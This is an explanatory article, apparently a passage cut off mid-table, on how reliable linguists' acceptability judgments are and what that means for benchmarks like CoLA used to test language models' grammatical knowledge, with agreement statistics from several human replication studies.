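# Acceptability judgments as a test of grammatical knowledge in language models: how reproducible they are and how they depend on the speaker's exposure to language

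## What is an acceptability judgment, and why are language models tested with it?

An acceptability judgment is a speaker's report of how natural a sentence sounds in their native language. Most English speakers accept "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" and reject "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?", although nobody taught them a rule about it. Linguists have based theories of grammar on such judgments since the 1950s. More recently, computer scientists have used them to test whether language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, have learned grammar too. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced a widely used English dataset for this purpose, CoLA (the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability), assembled from example sentences in the linguistics literature.

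A model's score on a dataset of acceptability judgments measures how often its judgments match human ones, so any fault in the human judgments also affects the score. If another speaker, or the same speaker on another day, would have judged a sentence differently, the model's disagreement with the recorded judgment is weak evidence that it lacks grammatical knowledge.

### Acceptable and grammatical

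Researchers observe a sentence's acceptability by asking speakers about it. Schütze and Sprouse, in *Judgment Data*, compare acceptability with loudness or pain. It arises spontaneously in the person, and no instrument measures it directly, so researchers rely on what the person reports. Grammaticality is whether a speaker's mental grammar, or a linguist's theory of it, allows the sentence. Researchers can't observe grammaticality and have to infer it from acceptability.

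A sentence can be grammatical but unacceptable to speakers. English lets a clause modify a noun, as in "The rat the cat killed ate the malt". Modifying "the cat" in the same way gives "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". The second step follows the same rules as the first, and the sentence has a definite meaning (the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat, the rat ate the malt), but almost everyone rejects it. Linguists call this structure centre-embedding and usually attribute the rejection to memory limits, since the reader has to remember three nouns before reaching the first verb. Juzek and Häussler (2020), in *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, give two reasons to believe this explanation. People accept such sentences more easily in print than in speech, and writers occasionally produce them, while speakers almost never do. If the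 grammar ruled out the structure, print shouldn't make it more acceptable. A few linguists, however, treat the limit on embedding as part of the grammar.

The opposite case is a sentence that lacks something English requires and doesn't sound any the worse for it:

"The chef who the waiter who the busboy offended frequently admired the musicians."

The sentence has a verb for the busboy ("offended") and one for the chef ("admired"), but none for the waiter. The complete version reads "offended appreciated admired". In English experiments, people have rated the broken sentence as high as the complete one or higher, an effect called the missing-verb illusion. Frank and Ernst (2018), in *Judgements about double-embedded relative clauses differ between languages*, measured it with 38 native speakers of English on a scale from 1 to 7. Sentences of this type averaged 2.86 without the middle verb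 and 2.52 with it. Both ratings are low, so "illusion" slightly overstates the effect. The ungrammatical version sounds bad, but no worse than the grammatical one. The effect did not appear in Dutch, where the complete sentences averaged 2.79 and the ones without the middle verb 2.32. Dutch puts the verb at the end of a relative clause, so its readers see several verbs in a row much more often, which may be why they notice when one is missing.

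### Why linguists rely on judgments

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that a grammar should produce all the strings of words that native speakers accept, and no others. Most later work in generative grammar (the attempt to write explicit rules that produce every sentence of a language) has tried to meet this standard. Linguists therefore test a theory by comparing its predictions with speakers' judgments.

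The centre-embedded sentences show why the standard needs a qualification. Chomsky supplied one in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) by distinguishing competence from performance. Competence is what a speaker knows of the language, and performance is what the speaker does with it on a given occasion, including false starts, lapses of attention and the effects of limited memory. Grammaticality is a matter of competence and acceptability a matter of performance, and grammar is only one of several things that decide how acceptable a sentence sounds. Chomsky also granted that speakers may be wrong about their own knowledge, and doubted that anyone would ever find a test that settles grammaticality outright. He thought sharper data could wait, because theories at the time could not account even for the many clear cases.

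*The empirical base of linguistics* (Schütze 2019, a reprint of a 1996 book) gives four reasons to use acceptability judgments rather than rely only on recordings of speech. The sentences that decide between two theories are often so rare that a linguist could search recordings for years without finding one. Recordings also contain no negative evidence, since a sentence may be missing because it is impossible or because nobody needed it. What people say also includes slips that they would reject if asked. The fourth reason is that a judgment strips away the communicative purpose of speech and so gives a better view of the structure underneath. This reason is more contentious because it assumes that grammar is a separate mental capacity.

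Schütze's main point, however, is that judging a sentence is itself a kind of performance, open to at least as many disturbances as speaking, and probably more. Judgments therefore don't give the direct access to competence, free of the noise of ordinary speech, that some linguists had come to assume. Linguists made this worse by often using the author of the theory under test as the only subject, without sampling speakers or controlling the order of the sentences. Whether this practice has filled the literature with wrong judgments is a separate dispute, on which there is now a good deal of data. Schütze proposes to keep using judgments, but to study how people arrive at them and then control for whatever interferes.

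If a theorist can blame performance for any judgment that contradicts the theory, no judgment can ever refute it. Chomsky's answer, which Schütze reports, is that critics confuse evidence with definition. Litmus paper gives evidence that a liquid is an acid, but chemists don't define acids by litmus paper. That seems right, but it doesn't say when blaming performance is legitimate. Schütze adds that anyone who calls an unacceptable sentence grammatical must show that the disturbing factor exists independently of grammar. The memory account of the rat sentence has some evidence of that kind, but many other accounts that blame performance would not.

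### Three ways to ask a speaker

In the simplest acceptability task, speakers answer yes or no to whether a sentence is possible in their language. The task is quick, and its answers have the same form as the predictions of most grammatical theories, which is why CoLA uses it. But Schütze and Sprouse point out that two speakers may draw the line between yes and no in different places, and that neither line is guaranteed to match the grammar's. Two people could therefore find a sentence equally odd and still give opposite answers.

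Ratings, typically from 1 to 7, show how large a difference in acceptability is. However, the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same to a speaker as the step from 4 to 5, and some people never use the bottom half of the scale. Researchers correct for the second problem by converting ratings to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each rating is from that person's average.

In a forced choice, the speaker sees two sentences together and picks the better one. The sentences are usually a minimal pair, which means they differ in one respect and only one of them is acceptable. If there is no real difference, the choices should split about evenly. Schütze and Sprouse consider this the most sensitive task for detecting that a difference exists, but it doesn't measure how acceptable each sentence is. A forced choice between the chef sentence and its complete version would show which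 one people prefer, but not that they dislike both. Also, no pair is perfectly minimal. Juzek and Häussler note that even "It is raining" and "It are raining" differ in sound as well as in agreement.

When speakers give a yes-or-no verdict or a rating, they judge a single sentence without seeing a counterpart. This is more demanding than a forced choice between two sentences, and there is no reason to expect the same level of agreement in both kinds of task.

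### Three ways to test a model

The first method trains a classifier. Researchers take a neural network that has already learned from text and train it further on thousands of sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, until its yes-or-no answers come close to the labels. Then they score it on new sentences. Warstadt and colleagues chose this design because it yields the same kind of verdict that linguists publish. The drawback is that some of the network's success may come from the labelled examples and not from anything it had already learned about grammar.

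The second method needs no lessons. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far, and those numbers combine into a probability for the whole string. In practice one adds logarithms:

log P(sentence) = log p(word 1) + log p(word 2, given word 1) + log p(word 3, given words 1 and 2) + …

This string probability does not measure acceptability. Nobody had said "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" before Chomsky used it as an example in 1957, yet it is grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are not. *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016) points out that "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is less probable because people mention yaks less often. Long sentences also get lower probabilities than short ones. A fixed probability threshold cannot solve the problem,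 because a language has infinitely many sentences and only finitely many can reach any given threshold. Since probabilities add up to 1, for example, at most a hundred sentences can each have a probability of 0.01 or more. Lau and colleagues therefore correct the score. Their simplest correction divides the log probability by the length of the sentence, and others also adjust for the frequency of its words.

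The more common remedy is to compare the two sentences in a minimal pair and count the model right if it gives the acceptable one the higher probability. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why this can work. They argue that a string's probability depends on how likely anyone is to want to express its message and on whether the string expresses it without a grammatical error. If both sentences carry the same message, only the second factor can make their probabilities differ. If the messages differ, the comparison can go wrong for reasons unrelated to grammar. For example, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about a single moon.

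The third method is to ask the model directly whether a sentence is grammatical, or which of two sentences is better. This resembles what linguists do with people, and it works with commercial models whose probabilities are not public. But a correct answer takes more than knowledge of grammar. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would fail the question even if its knowledge of sentence structure were intact. Some models also choose a sentence by its position in the pair. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, gave 19 openly available models 1,444 Ukrainian pairs twice, swapping the order of the two sentences the second time. Ten of the models chose the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of the pairs.

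The distinction between competence and performance therefore applies to models too. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes how critics have used it to set language models aside, on the ground that they capture only patterns of use. But someone who excuses a human for failing on the rat sentence should at least check whether a model that fails a direct question does so because it lacks the grammatical knowledge or because it can't handle the question.

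### Why accuracy misleads

Datasets of this kind are rarely balanced. In CoLA 70.5% of the sentences carry the label "acceptable", so a program that says yes to everything is right about 70% of the time. Two other measures correct for this. Let *a* be the number of acceptable sentences that a judge accepts, *b* the acceptable ones it rejects, *c* the unacceptable ones it accepts, *d* the unacceptable ones it rejects, and *n* the total. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is

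MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two sets of yes-or-no verdicts. It runs from −1 to 1, and unrelated verdicts average 0 however lopsided the dataset. Cohen's kappa starts from the observed share of agreement and subtracts what chance would give:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ = (*a* + *d*) / *n* and *p*ₑ = [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) + (*c* + *d*)(*b* + *d*)] / *n*²

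Here are four invented judges and 100 sentences, 70 of them acceptable.

| Judge | Accepts, of 70 acceptable | Rejects, of 30 unacceptable | Accuracy | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes to everything | 70 | 0 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Says yes at random, nine times in ten | 63 | 3 | 66% | 0 | 0 |
| Gets 70% of each kind right | 49 | 21 | 70% | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Gets 90% of the acceptable and 70% of the unacceptable right | 63 | 21 | 84% | 0.61 | 0.61 |

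The first and third judges have the same accuracy, but the first does not distinguish good sentences from bad ones. Its MCC is zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. The third judge's MCC has a numerator of 49 × 21 − 21 × 9 = 840 and a denominator of about 2,262, which gives 0.37. Its chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.532, so its kappa is 0.168 / 0.468, or 0.36.

MCC is the usual score for models on CoLA. Kappa is more common when two people have rated the same items and neither set of answers is treated as correct. In the Ukrainian study, two of the authors, both native speakers, independently rated 368 of the pairs. They agreed on 98.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.963. These figures imply a chance agreement of about one half, as expected when raters choose between two sentences.

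### Reliability and validity

A high kappa shows that a measurement is reliable, meaning that it gives the same answers when repeated, either with the same speaker some weeks later (test-retest reliability) or with other speakers judging the same contrast (replication). A measurement is valid if it measures what the researcher takes it to measure, here knowledge of grammar. Judgments can be reliable without being valid. Every speaker of English could reject the rat sentence on every occasion, and it would still be wrong to conclude that the grammar forbids it. Larger samples make a verdict more reliable, but they don't correct for a factor that distorts everyone's judgments in the same way, which researchers have to identify and remove.

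Babarytskyi and colleagues based the answer key for their Ukrainian pairs on the official orthography and usage handbooks, and they state that the set measures agreement with a codified standard. Some phrases the key counts as wrong dominate everyday usage, so a model that loses points on them may have learned what Ukrainians say. Warstadt and colleagues kept such cases out of CoLA by excluding sentences that break only prescriptive rules, such as the one against ending a sentence with a preposition. A model that always picks the sentence in a given position will also give perfectly reliable answers, because it repeats the same choices on every run, but those choices don't depend on grammar.

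## How was CoLA made, and how far do people agree with its labels?

Warstadt and colleagues built CoLA from 10,657 English sentences in 23 linguistics publications. They labelled each sentence acceptable or unacceptable, following the original author's judgment wherever they could. They asked five linguistics students to judge only 200 of the sentences, and a majority of the students disagreed with the label on about one in eight of those.

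### Where the sentences come from

A dataset like CoLA needs unacceptable sentences, which native speakers rarely produce. Some earlier projects made them by deleting or inserting words in real sentences, or by machine-translating sentences into another language and back. Others used essays by learners of English. Warstadt and colleagues preferred linguists' examples because they come with acceptability judgments and are built to isolate one construction. An unacceptable example is therefore usually wrong for a single identifiable reason and closely resembles an acceptable one. A sentence with scrambled words may be wrong in several ways, and a program could probably detect it with much less knowledge of grammar.

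Six syntax textbooks supply half of the corpus. The largest source is one of these textbooks, by Jong-Bok Kim and Peter Sells, with 1,965 sentences. The next largest are Beth Levin's reference work on English verbs (1,459) and John Ross's 1967 dissertation on which parts of a sentence a question word can move out of (1,029). Most of the other sources are articles on one topic, such as comparatives or the passive. The share of acceptable sentences ranges from 57.1% in an article on relative clauses to 84.5% in one of the textbooks.

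CoLA is not a sample of ordinary English. Warstadt and colleagues tagged part of the corpus by construction, and more than 40% of the tagged sentences had a verb with its subject and objects in an unusual arrangement, as in the passive. Most other constructions appeared in 10–20% of the tagged sentences. They concede that the corpus probably has biases that their tags don't show, but they doubt that anyone could describe a balanced one, since linguists have no agreed list of the important constructions.

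### Which bad sentences the authors left out

The corpus keeps every usable acceptable sentence but leaves out four kinds of unacceptable ones. One kind is sentences that break only a schoolbook rule. Another is sentences with invented words, such as "This train is arrivable", which were left out because the language models of the time had fixed vocabularies and could not have processed them.

The third kind is bad on only one reading. Linguists put a star in front of "He loves John" to show that it can't mean that John loves himself. The sentence is good if it is about two different men, and there is no simple way to tell the judge in a yes-or-no task which reading to consider.

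Sentences of the last kind are odd because of how the world works. "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour" makes sense only in a fanciful situation, which Warstadt and colleagues treat as a matter of world knowledge. They did keep sentences whose meaning violates a requirement of a particular word, such as "Kim persuaded it to rain", where "persuade" needs an object that can be persuaded. The two kinds are hard to separate, since a reader who can imagine a very long fall can probably also imagine a rainmaker to persuade, and Warstadt and colleagues had to sort such cases by hand.

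### From a printed example to a label

Linguists mark a bad sentence with a star, but they also use "?" for a doubtful sentence, "??" for a worse one, and "#" for one that is odd in meaning or context. Fewer than 3% of the examples had these intermediate marks. Warstadt and colleagues dropped the sentences marked "?" or "#" and labelled those marked "??" or "\*?" unacceptable. Dropping sentences that linguists were unsure about should make agreement with the labels look higher than it would be for linguists' examples in general. Labelling the others unacceptable treats doubtful judgments as definite, but it can affect only a small part of the corpus.

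Many examples also needed rewriting. Linguists often print two sentences as one, as in "Betsy buttered (\*at) the toast", which is good without "at" and bad with it. CoLA lists these as two sentences. Where a source gave only a phrase, CoLA completes it, so the starred "The Bill's book" became "The Bill's book has a red cover". CoLA also replaces any word that is not among the 100,000 most frequent in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. In "That new handle unscrews easily", for example, "unscrews" became "detaches", a verb chosen to show the same grammatical pattern.

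The original linguist never judged the edited sentences, so their labels rest on the assumption that these changes, which look harmless, made no difference. Splitting an example in two matters more, because the book prints a sentence like "Betsy buttered at the toast" next to its acceptable counterpart, usually with a paragraph explaining what is at issue, while CoLA presents it alone.

According to *The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018), the guide that comes with the download, each line holds a code for the source, the label as 0 or 1, the mark the original author printed, and the sentence. Anyone can therefore find the labels that were originally something other than a plain star.

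### What the labels look like

These ten sentences come from the samples that the authors print in their paper and in the guide.

| Sentence | Label | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| They can sing. | acceptable | textbook |
| many evidence was provided. | unacceptable | textbook |
| The gardener planted roses in the garden. | acceptable | textbook |
| The more books I ask to whom he will give, the more he reads. | unacceptable | article on comparatives |
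| I said that my father, he was tight as a hoot-owl. | acceptable | dissertation |
| The men would have been all working. | acceptable | article on movement |
| Who do you think that will question Seamus first? | unacceptable | textbook |
| Usually, any lion is majestic. | unacceptable | article on modality |
| Books were sent to each other by the students. | unacceptable | article on the passive |
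| In which way is Sandy very anxious to see if the students … solve the homework problem? | unacceptable | article on ellipsis |

Few people would dispute the first four labels. The hoot-owl sentence is fine in conversation, but a reader judging it as written English could well reject it. "The men would have been all working" is labelled acceptable, but many readers would want to move "all" to the left. Most people find the Seamus sentence better without "that", but not everyone finds it bad as it stands.

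The Sandy sentence, given here slightly shortened, raises a different issue. It is bad if "in which way" refers to how the students will solve the problem, presumably the reading the linguists intended. A reader can also take the phrase to refer to the way in which Sandy is anxious. That question is strange but seems grammatical. If so, the sentence is bad only on one reading and belongs with "He loves John" among the exclusions. A person or a model that accepts it has arguably made no mistake but is marked wrong under the corpus's label.

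### How the authors divided the corpus

To test whether a classifier had learned something general or had only adapted to its training examples, Warstadt and colleagues used six of the 23 sources, called out-of-domain, only for testing. The other 17, called in-domain, provide the training sentences and some of the test sentences.

| Part | In-domain (17 sources) | Out-of-domain (6 sources) |
|---|---|---|
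| Training | 8,551 | none |
| Development | 527 | 516 |
| Test | 530 | 533 |

Developers use the development sentences to compare versions of a model while they build it, and the test sentences for the final score. The labels of the 1,063 test sentences are private. A classifier that does well on the first column and badly on the second has probably learned the habits of particular sources, or the constructions they discuss, rather than English grammar more broadly.

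### Five students and 200 sentences

The reliability of published judgments was already disputed when CoLA appeared, and Warstadt and colleagues took no side. They ran a small check of CoLA's labels, in which five linguistics PhD students, all native English speakers, judged 200 sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. The sentences included 100 from each of the two development sets.

| Comparison | Agreement | MCC |
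|---|---|---|
| One student with the labels (average of five) | 86.1% | 0.697 |
| Majority of the five with the labels | 87% | 0.713 |
| One student with the majority of the five (average) | 93% | 0.852 |

The majority figure implies that most of the students disagreed with 13% of the labels, or 26 of the 200. The paper's table of results differs slightly, giving the majority's agreement as 87% for the in-domain half and 91% for the out-of-domain half, which average 89%, so the rate of disagreement may be 11%. The difference hardly matters with a sample this small. Even if 13% is right for these 200 sentences, the rate for the whole corpus could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 18%.

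The figure is also consistent with the finding that about 95% of published English contrasts replicate with other speakers, because a contrast is a claim about which of two sentences is better, and these students judged each sentence alone.

The students tended to depart from the labels on the same sentences, so carelessness can't explain much of the mismatch. If each student had missed the label on a random 13.9% of the sentences, independently of the others, three or more of them would have missed it together on only about 2% of sentences. The majority would then have matched the labels about 98% of the time, but in fact it did barely better than a single student.

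The 93% seems to point the same way, since it suggests that the students were much closer to one another than to the linguists who wrote the examples. But each student's own vote helps to decide the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. A fairer question is how often two students agreed with each other, and the 93% narrows the answer down quite well. Five votes can divide in only three ways:

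| Division of the votes | Students who agree with the majority | Pairs of students who agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 40% |

Given the 93% average in the middle column, two students agreed with each other on between 86% and 89.5% of the sentences. The lower figure holds if every divided vote was 4 to 1, in which case 35% of the sentences divided the students. The higher figure holds if every divided vote was 3 to 2, in which case 17.5% did. Any mixture falls in between. A student agreed with the label on 86.1% of the sentences, so the gap between agreement with another student and agreement with the label is at most about three and a half points, not the seven it appeared to be, and may be close to zero.

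The students' disagreements with the labels tend to fall on the same sentences, which still needs explaining. The linguists may have judged by a different standard from the students, for instance because they had a particular reading or dialect in mind. That would be a systematic difference. Or the linguist may have misjudged that one sentence, which would be random error in the labels, since a single bad label makes all five students count as wrong. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking the original linguists to judge the sentences again would help, and so would examining the sentences themselves, which is possible because Warstadt and colleagues published the students' answers along with the corpus.

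### Why the labels and the students differ

Warstadt and colleagues put errors from scanning the source texts at 1–2%, and attribute the rest of the disagreement to missing context and dialect differences. An earlier draft of the paper describes the clerical errors as copying mistakes that changed a sentence's acceptability or lost its original mark. If the star that marks a sentence as unacceptable is lost, the sentence enters the corpus labelled as acceptable. The draft also blames unreliable judgments in the source texts.

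The account is plausible and fits the examples above. The Sandy sentence lacks the context to show which question is at issue, and the hoot-owl sentence depends on a way of speaking. But apart from the scanning errors, the paper does not report how many of the mismatches each cause explains. This matters because the right response depends on the cause. A scanning error is a mistake in the corpus that can be corrected. A sentence that is good in one dialect and bad in another has no single correct label, and asking more speakers would only show how many of them belong to each group.

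The students were also an unusual group. People who study syntax for a living have probably seen some of these examples before, perhaps in the textbooks that supply half of the corpus, and know which ones are supposed to be acceptable. If so, ordinary speakers should agree with the labels less.

### What happened with ordinary speakers

A second check used people without that training. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people do on the nine tasks in GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a widely used set of tests for language models that includes CoLA. For each task, they hired workers through an online platform and gave them short instructions and 20 examples. The workers could check their answers to the examples against the correct ones. They needed at least 65% right to continue, although the platform could not stop them from changing an answer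 after seeing the solution. Five workers then judged each of 500 sentences from CoLA's test set, and the majority judgment counted as the human answer.

The workers' majority judgments had an MCC of 0.664 with the labels, against 0.713 for the students. Nangia and Bowman believe that the students did better because they were experts, and call their own figure a conservative estimate that more training would raise. They may be right, but with 200 sentences in one check and 500 in the other, a gap of 0.05 could easily come from the choice of sentences. The workers had also just practised on CoLA's own labels, so expertise was not the only difference between the groups.

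Expertise seems to matter surprisingly little. Workers who had seen 20 examples agreed with CoLA's labels about as well as the linguistics students did. Their MCC was 0.664, which corresponds to a mismatch of about 14% if about 70% of the sentences are acceptable and errors in the two directions are equally common. The workers' similar result makes it less likely that the students' agreement came mainly from recognising textbook examples.

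Nangia and Bowman then looked only at the sentences on which all five workers agreed, and the MCC rose to 0.836. They point out that leaving out divided votes can remove both sentences that the instructions didn't prepare people for and sentences that are genuinely hard. To separate the two, they scored BERT, a language model from Google, on the same sentences. BERT had already been trained on CoLA's thousands of labelled examples, so unclear instructions should not have held it back. Its MCC also rose, from 0.605 to 0.692, about half the workers' gain. This suggests that some of the divided sentences really are harder, and that people also lose points because they don't know CoLA's conventions. However, the comparison favours the workers, because selecting sentences on which they agreed removes most of their careless answers but leaves BERT's mistakes in.

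Even on these sentences, the workers' MCC was only 0.836. Under the same assumptions as before, this means that all five workers disagree with the label on about 7% of them. Five people are unlikely to make the same careless mistake on a sentence, so carelessness is a poor explanation. Either the label is wrong, or the linguist judged the sentence by a standard that ordinary speakers don't share, at least when they see it without its context. These disagreements are better evidence against particular labels than the students' averages are.

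### The labels that nobody checked

Together the two checks covered at most 700 sentences, under 7% of the corpus, all from the development and test sets. Neither included any of the 8,551 training sentences. If the training labels are about as disputable as the others, most speakers would disagree with more than a thousand of them. A classifier may learn whatever pattern those disputed labels have, and it could then match the test labels better than people do without knowing more grammar.

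Warstadt and Bowman later tagged all 1,043 development sentences for 63 grammatical features. The tags can show which constructions models tend to judge differently from the labels, but they don't include new judgments of acceptability. A proper audit would have several speakers judge the training sentences again, and would record whether each mismatch with the original label came from a copying error, a missing context or a difference between speakers.

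## Do published English judgments hold up when ordinary speakers are asked?

When ordinary English speakers compare a pair of sentences from the linguistics literature, they clearly prefer the one the linguist called acceptable about 19 times in 20. They disagree with the linguist much more often when they judge sentences one at a time. In one study, their average rating contradicted the published judgment on a fifth of the sentences. This higher rate of disagreement is more relevant to CoLA because its labels are judgments of single sentences.

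### The dispute over informal judgments

Gibson and Fedorenko (2010), in *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research*, argued against trusting judgments that come only from a paper's author and perhaps a few colleagues. One reason is that authors usually test a single example, so a difference between two sentences may come from the particular words and not from the structure. The other is bias. Researchers tend to find fault with answers that contradict their hypothesis, for instance by deciding that the speaker must have a different dialect. Colleagues who know the hypothesis may use it to judge a difficult sentence, or may sense which answer the researcher hopes for and unintentionally give it. Gibson and Fedorenko therefore wanted linguists to test several versions of each sentence on people who don't know the hypothesis, and to analyse the answers statistically.

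Gibson and Fedorenko's main example concerns questions with several question words. Syntacticians had reported that "What did who buy where?" sounds better than "What did who buy?", and several theories build on this difference. Experiments with larger groups of speakers did not confirm it. Gibson and Fedorenko say there are many such cases, including one in Gibson's own doctoral thesis.

In a reply printed with Gibson and Fedorenko's letter, the linguists Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff accepted that bias is a problem but pointed out that an experiment can also mislead if it lacks the right comparison. Fedorenko and Gibson had found "Peter was trying to remember what who carried" about as bad as the same sentence with "when" at the end. Culicover and Jackendoff replaced "when" with "last week" and judged the new sentence worse than either. If they are right, some sentences with two question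 words are worse than their counterparts with three, and part of the original observation still holds. More participants would not have helped, because the experiment didn't include the "last week" version. Their evidence is again their own judgment, though, and they conceded that a rating study might help.

They also thought that a duty to test every judgment would cripple research, especially on languages whose speakers are hard to reach. They compared some judgments to optical illusions, which need no statistics to convince everyone who sees them. For English, at least, the time and money required are a weak objection. In *unhappiness*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, Gibson estimated that an online survey takes less than a day and costs under $50, not counting the work of designing it.

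In another objection, quoted in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the linguist Colin Phillips argued in 2008 that there is a crisis only if informal judgments have led to generalizations that are "widely accepted yet bogus". According to the slides, such errors do occur, and readers can't tell which published comparisons are sound. Gibson and Fedorenko argued in *The Need for Quantitative Methods in Syntax and Semantics Research* (2010) that researchers with stricter standards will then often ignore the theories.

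Phillips and some former students had found that formal experiments almost always confirmed the published claim, while their critics said that most of their own experiments revealed previously unknown patterns. Jon Sprouse and Diogo Almeida, who defended informal methods, saw that neither side's experience could show how common errors are. Critics had tested only a few contrasts and hadn't chosen them at random. Estimating an error rate takes a large random sample, which Sprouse and Almeida collected with Carson Schütze.

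### A random sample from one journal

Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, took 150 English sentences that authors in *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of theoretical syntax, had marked as unacceptable or doubtful between 2001 and 2010. They paired each sentence with an acceptable counterpart, taking 119 from the articles and constructing the other 31. They used eight versions of each pair, nearly all with the same words in both sentences, so that no single word could decide the result. One pair was a duplicate, which left 149.

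They recruited 936 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and assigned 312 to each of three tasks. The tasks were forced choice, rating sentences from 1 to 7, and magnitude estimation, in which participants score sentences in proportion to a reference sentence with a score of 100. About 100 people judged each contrast in each task. At $2.50 per person, the forced-choice experiment cost $780 in payments, or roughly $5 per contrast.

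| Task | Preference in the published direction (of 149) | Significant in that direction (of 148) |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | 147 | 127 (86%) |
| Ratings from 1 to 7 | 144 | 130 (88%) |
| Forced choice | 145 | 140 (95%) |

The last column comes from a recount by Mahowald, Graff and colleagues in *SNAP Judgments*, which counts 148 contrasts. A result is significant if chance would rarely produce it, and the test allows for differences between participants and between versions of a sentence. The three tasks differ much more in the last column than in the middle one. Ratings rarely reversed a published judgment, but it was harder to show with ratings that a small difference was real. Sprouse and colleagues prefer the forced-choice figure of 95% for that reason, and because a forced choice resembles the way linguists compare examples. Their margin of error is about five and a half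 points, so the true rate for the journal could be as low as 90%.

Eight contrasts failed in forced choice, and in four of these people significantly preferred the sentence that the linguist had marked as worse. Only four of the eight gave the same result in all three tasks:

| Published as worse | Published as better | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| There is likely a man to appear. | There is likely to appear a man. | the "worse" sentence |
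| Wallace stood more buckets in the garage than Gromit did in the basement. | Wallace stood more buckets than Gromit did in the garage. | the "worse" sentence |
| John wants for everyone you do to have fun. | The same sentence, but ending in "to have fun that you do" | neither |
| To whom did you give what? | What did you give to whom? | neither |

In the last two rows, people had no preference. They rated both sentences about John low and both sentences with "whom" fairly high.

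The Wallace example comes from a 2003 article by Phillips, the linguist who had doubted that there was a crisis. Phillips told Sprouse and colleagues that the reversal, if real, would strengthen the article's main analysis, because the original judgment had been an awkward exception to it. So a wrong judgment doesn't always favour its author's theory. Gibson and Fedorenko's account of bias implies that it usually does, but one case can't show how often wrong judgments favour their authors' theories.

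The 95% figure applies to only about half of the journal's English data. Sprouse and colleagues left out judgments about who a pronoun can refer to, what a sentence can mean, and intonation, as well as constructions that occur with only a few words. They estimate the excluded data make up 52% of the total.

Sprouse and colleagues also stress that the rate of agreement between linguists and participants doesn't show whose judgments are right. When the two disagree, participants may have misread a sentence because they didn't know the intended intonation, or the linguist may have been biased. Both may also be wrong even when they agree. Researchers would have to examine each contrast separately to find out, and Sprouse and colleagues knew of no one who had done this for the contrasts that produced disagreement.

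### Another hundred contrasts

Mahowald and colleagues, including Gibson, then repeated the study with 100 new contrasts from the same articles. They tested twelve versions of each contrast, most of which students in a psycholinguistics class at MIT had written. They analysed ratings from 224 people and forced choices from 201 others.

In each task, 92 of the contrasts were significant in the published direction; 89 held up in both tasks and 95 in at least one. Two contrasts were significantly reversed in forced choice and none in the ratings. These results are close to the earlier ones, although they come from a research group that included a leading critic of informal judgments. They may be slightly too favourable to the linguists, because Mahowald and colleagues dropped participants who chose the predicted sentence less than 60% of the time. Those participants probably weren't paying attention,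 but if they were, dropping them removed some genuine disagreement.

The sizes of the differences are more informative than the number of contrasts that passed the test. Participants chose the sentence published as acceptable more than 90% of the time in 52 contrasts, and 75% of the time or less in 19. Mahowald and colleagues found a continuum from contrasts on which nearly everyone agreed to contrasts with no preference at all. A linguist's star does not show where on this continuum a contrast lies. Averaged over all 100 contrasts, their figures show that a single choice matched the published judgment 85% of the time.

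One of the two reversals involves agreement between verb and noun. The published judgment is that "There seems to have appeared some new candidates" is unacceptable and "There seem to have appeared some new candidates" is acceptable. Participants rated the two about equally, and 61% chose the sentence with "seems". Mahowald and colleagues attribute this to a trend in colloquial English towards a singular verb after "there". If so, the linguist and the participants may speak differently.

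Another contrast held up in ratings but not in forced choice. A 2008 article marks "Bill devoured a ham, and Mary did so with a chicken" as unacceptable and the version with "did a similar thing with a chicken" as acceptable. People's ratings clearly agreed with the article, but in forced choice 54% picked "did so". Mahowald and colleagues suggest that "did so" is hard to interpret out of context and becomes clear when the other version is shown beside it. Showing the other version can therefore change how a sentence sounds, as well as letting people compare the two.

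### Sentences without a counterpart

Juzek and Häussler objected that theorists compare sentences across pairs and papers as well as within pairs, and discuss many acceptable sentences that have no unacceptable counterpart. These uses require the judgment of each sentence to be reliable on its own. Juzek and Häussler therefore drew 50 starred and 50 unmarked sentences independently from the same ten years of *Linguistic Inquiry*, and 111 Americans rated each sentence from 1 to 7.

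Some of their choices should have raised agreement. They took sentences only from papers that also used intermediate marks such as "?", so a plain star should mean the author found the sentence definitely bad. They also tried to exclude ambiguous and very complex sentences. Even so, 20 of the 100 average ratings fell on the wrong side of 4, the midpoint of the scale. Correcting for how each person used the scale reduced this to 15.

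| Sentence | Published verdict | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| John is much taller than Mary than Bill is. | acceptable | 2.50 |
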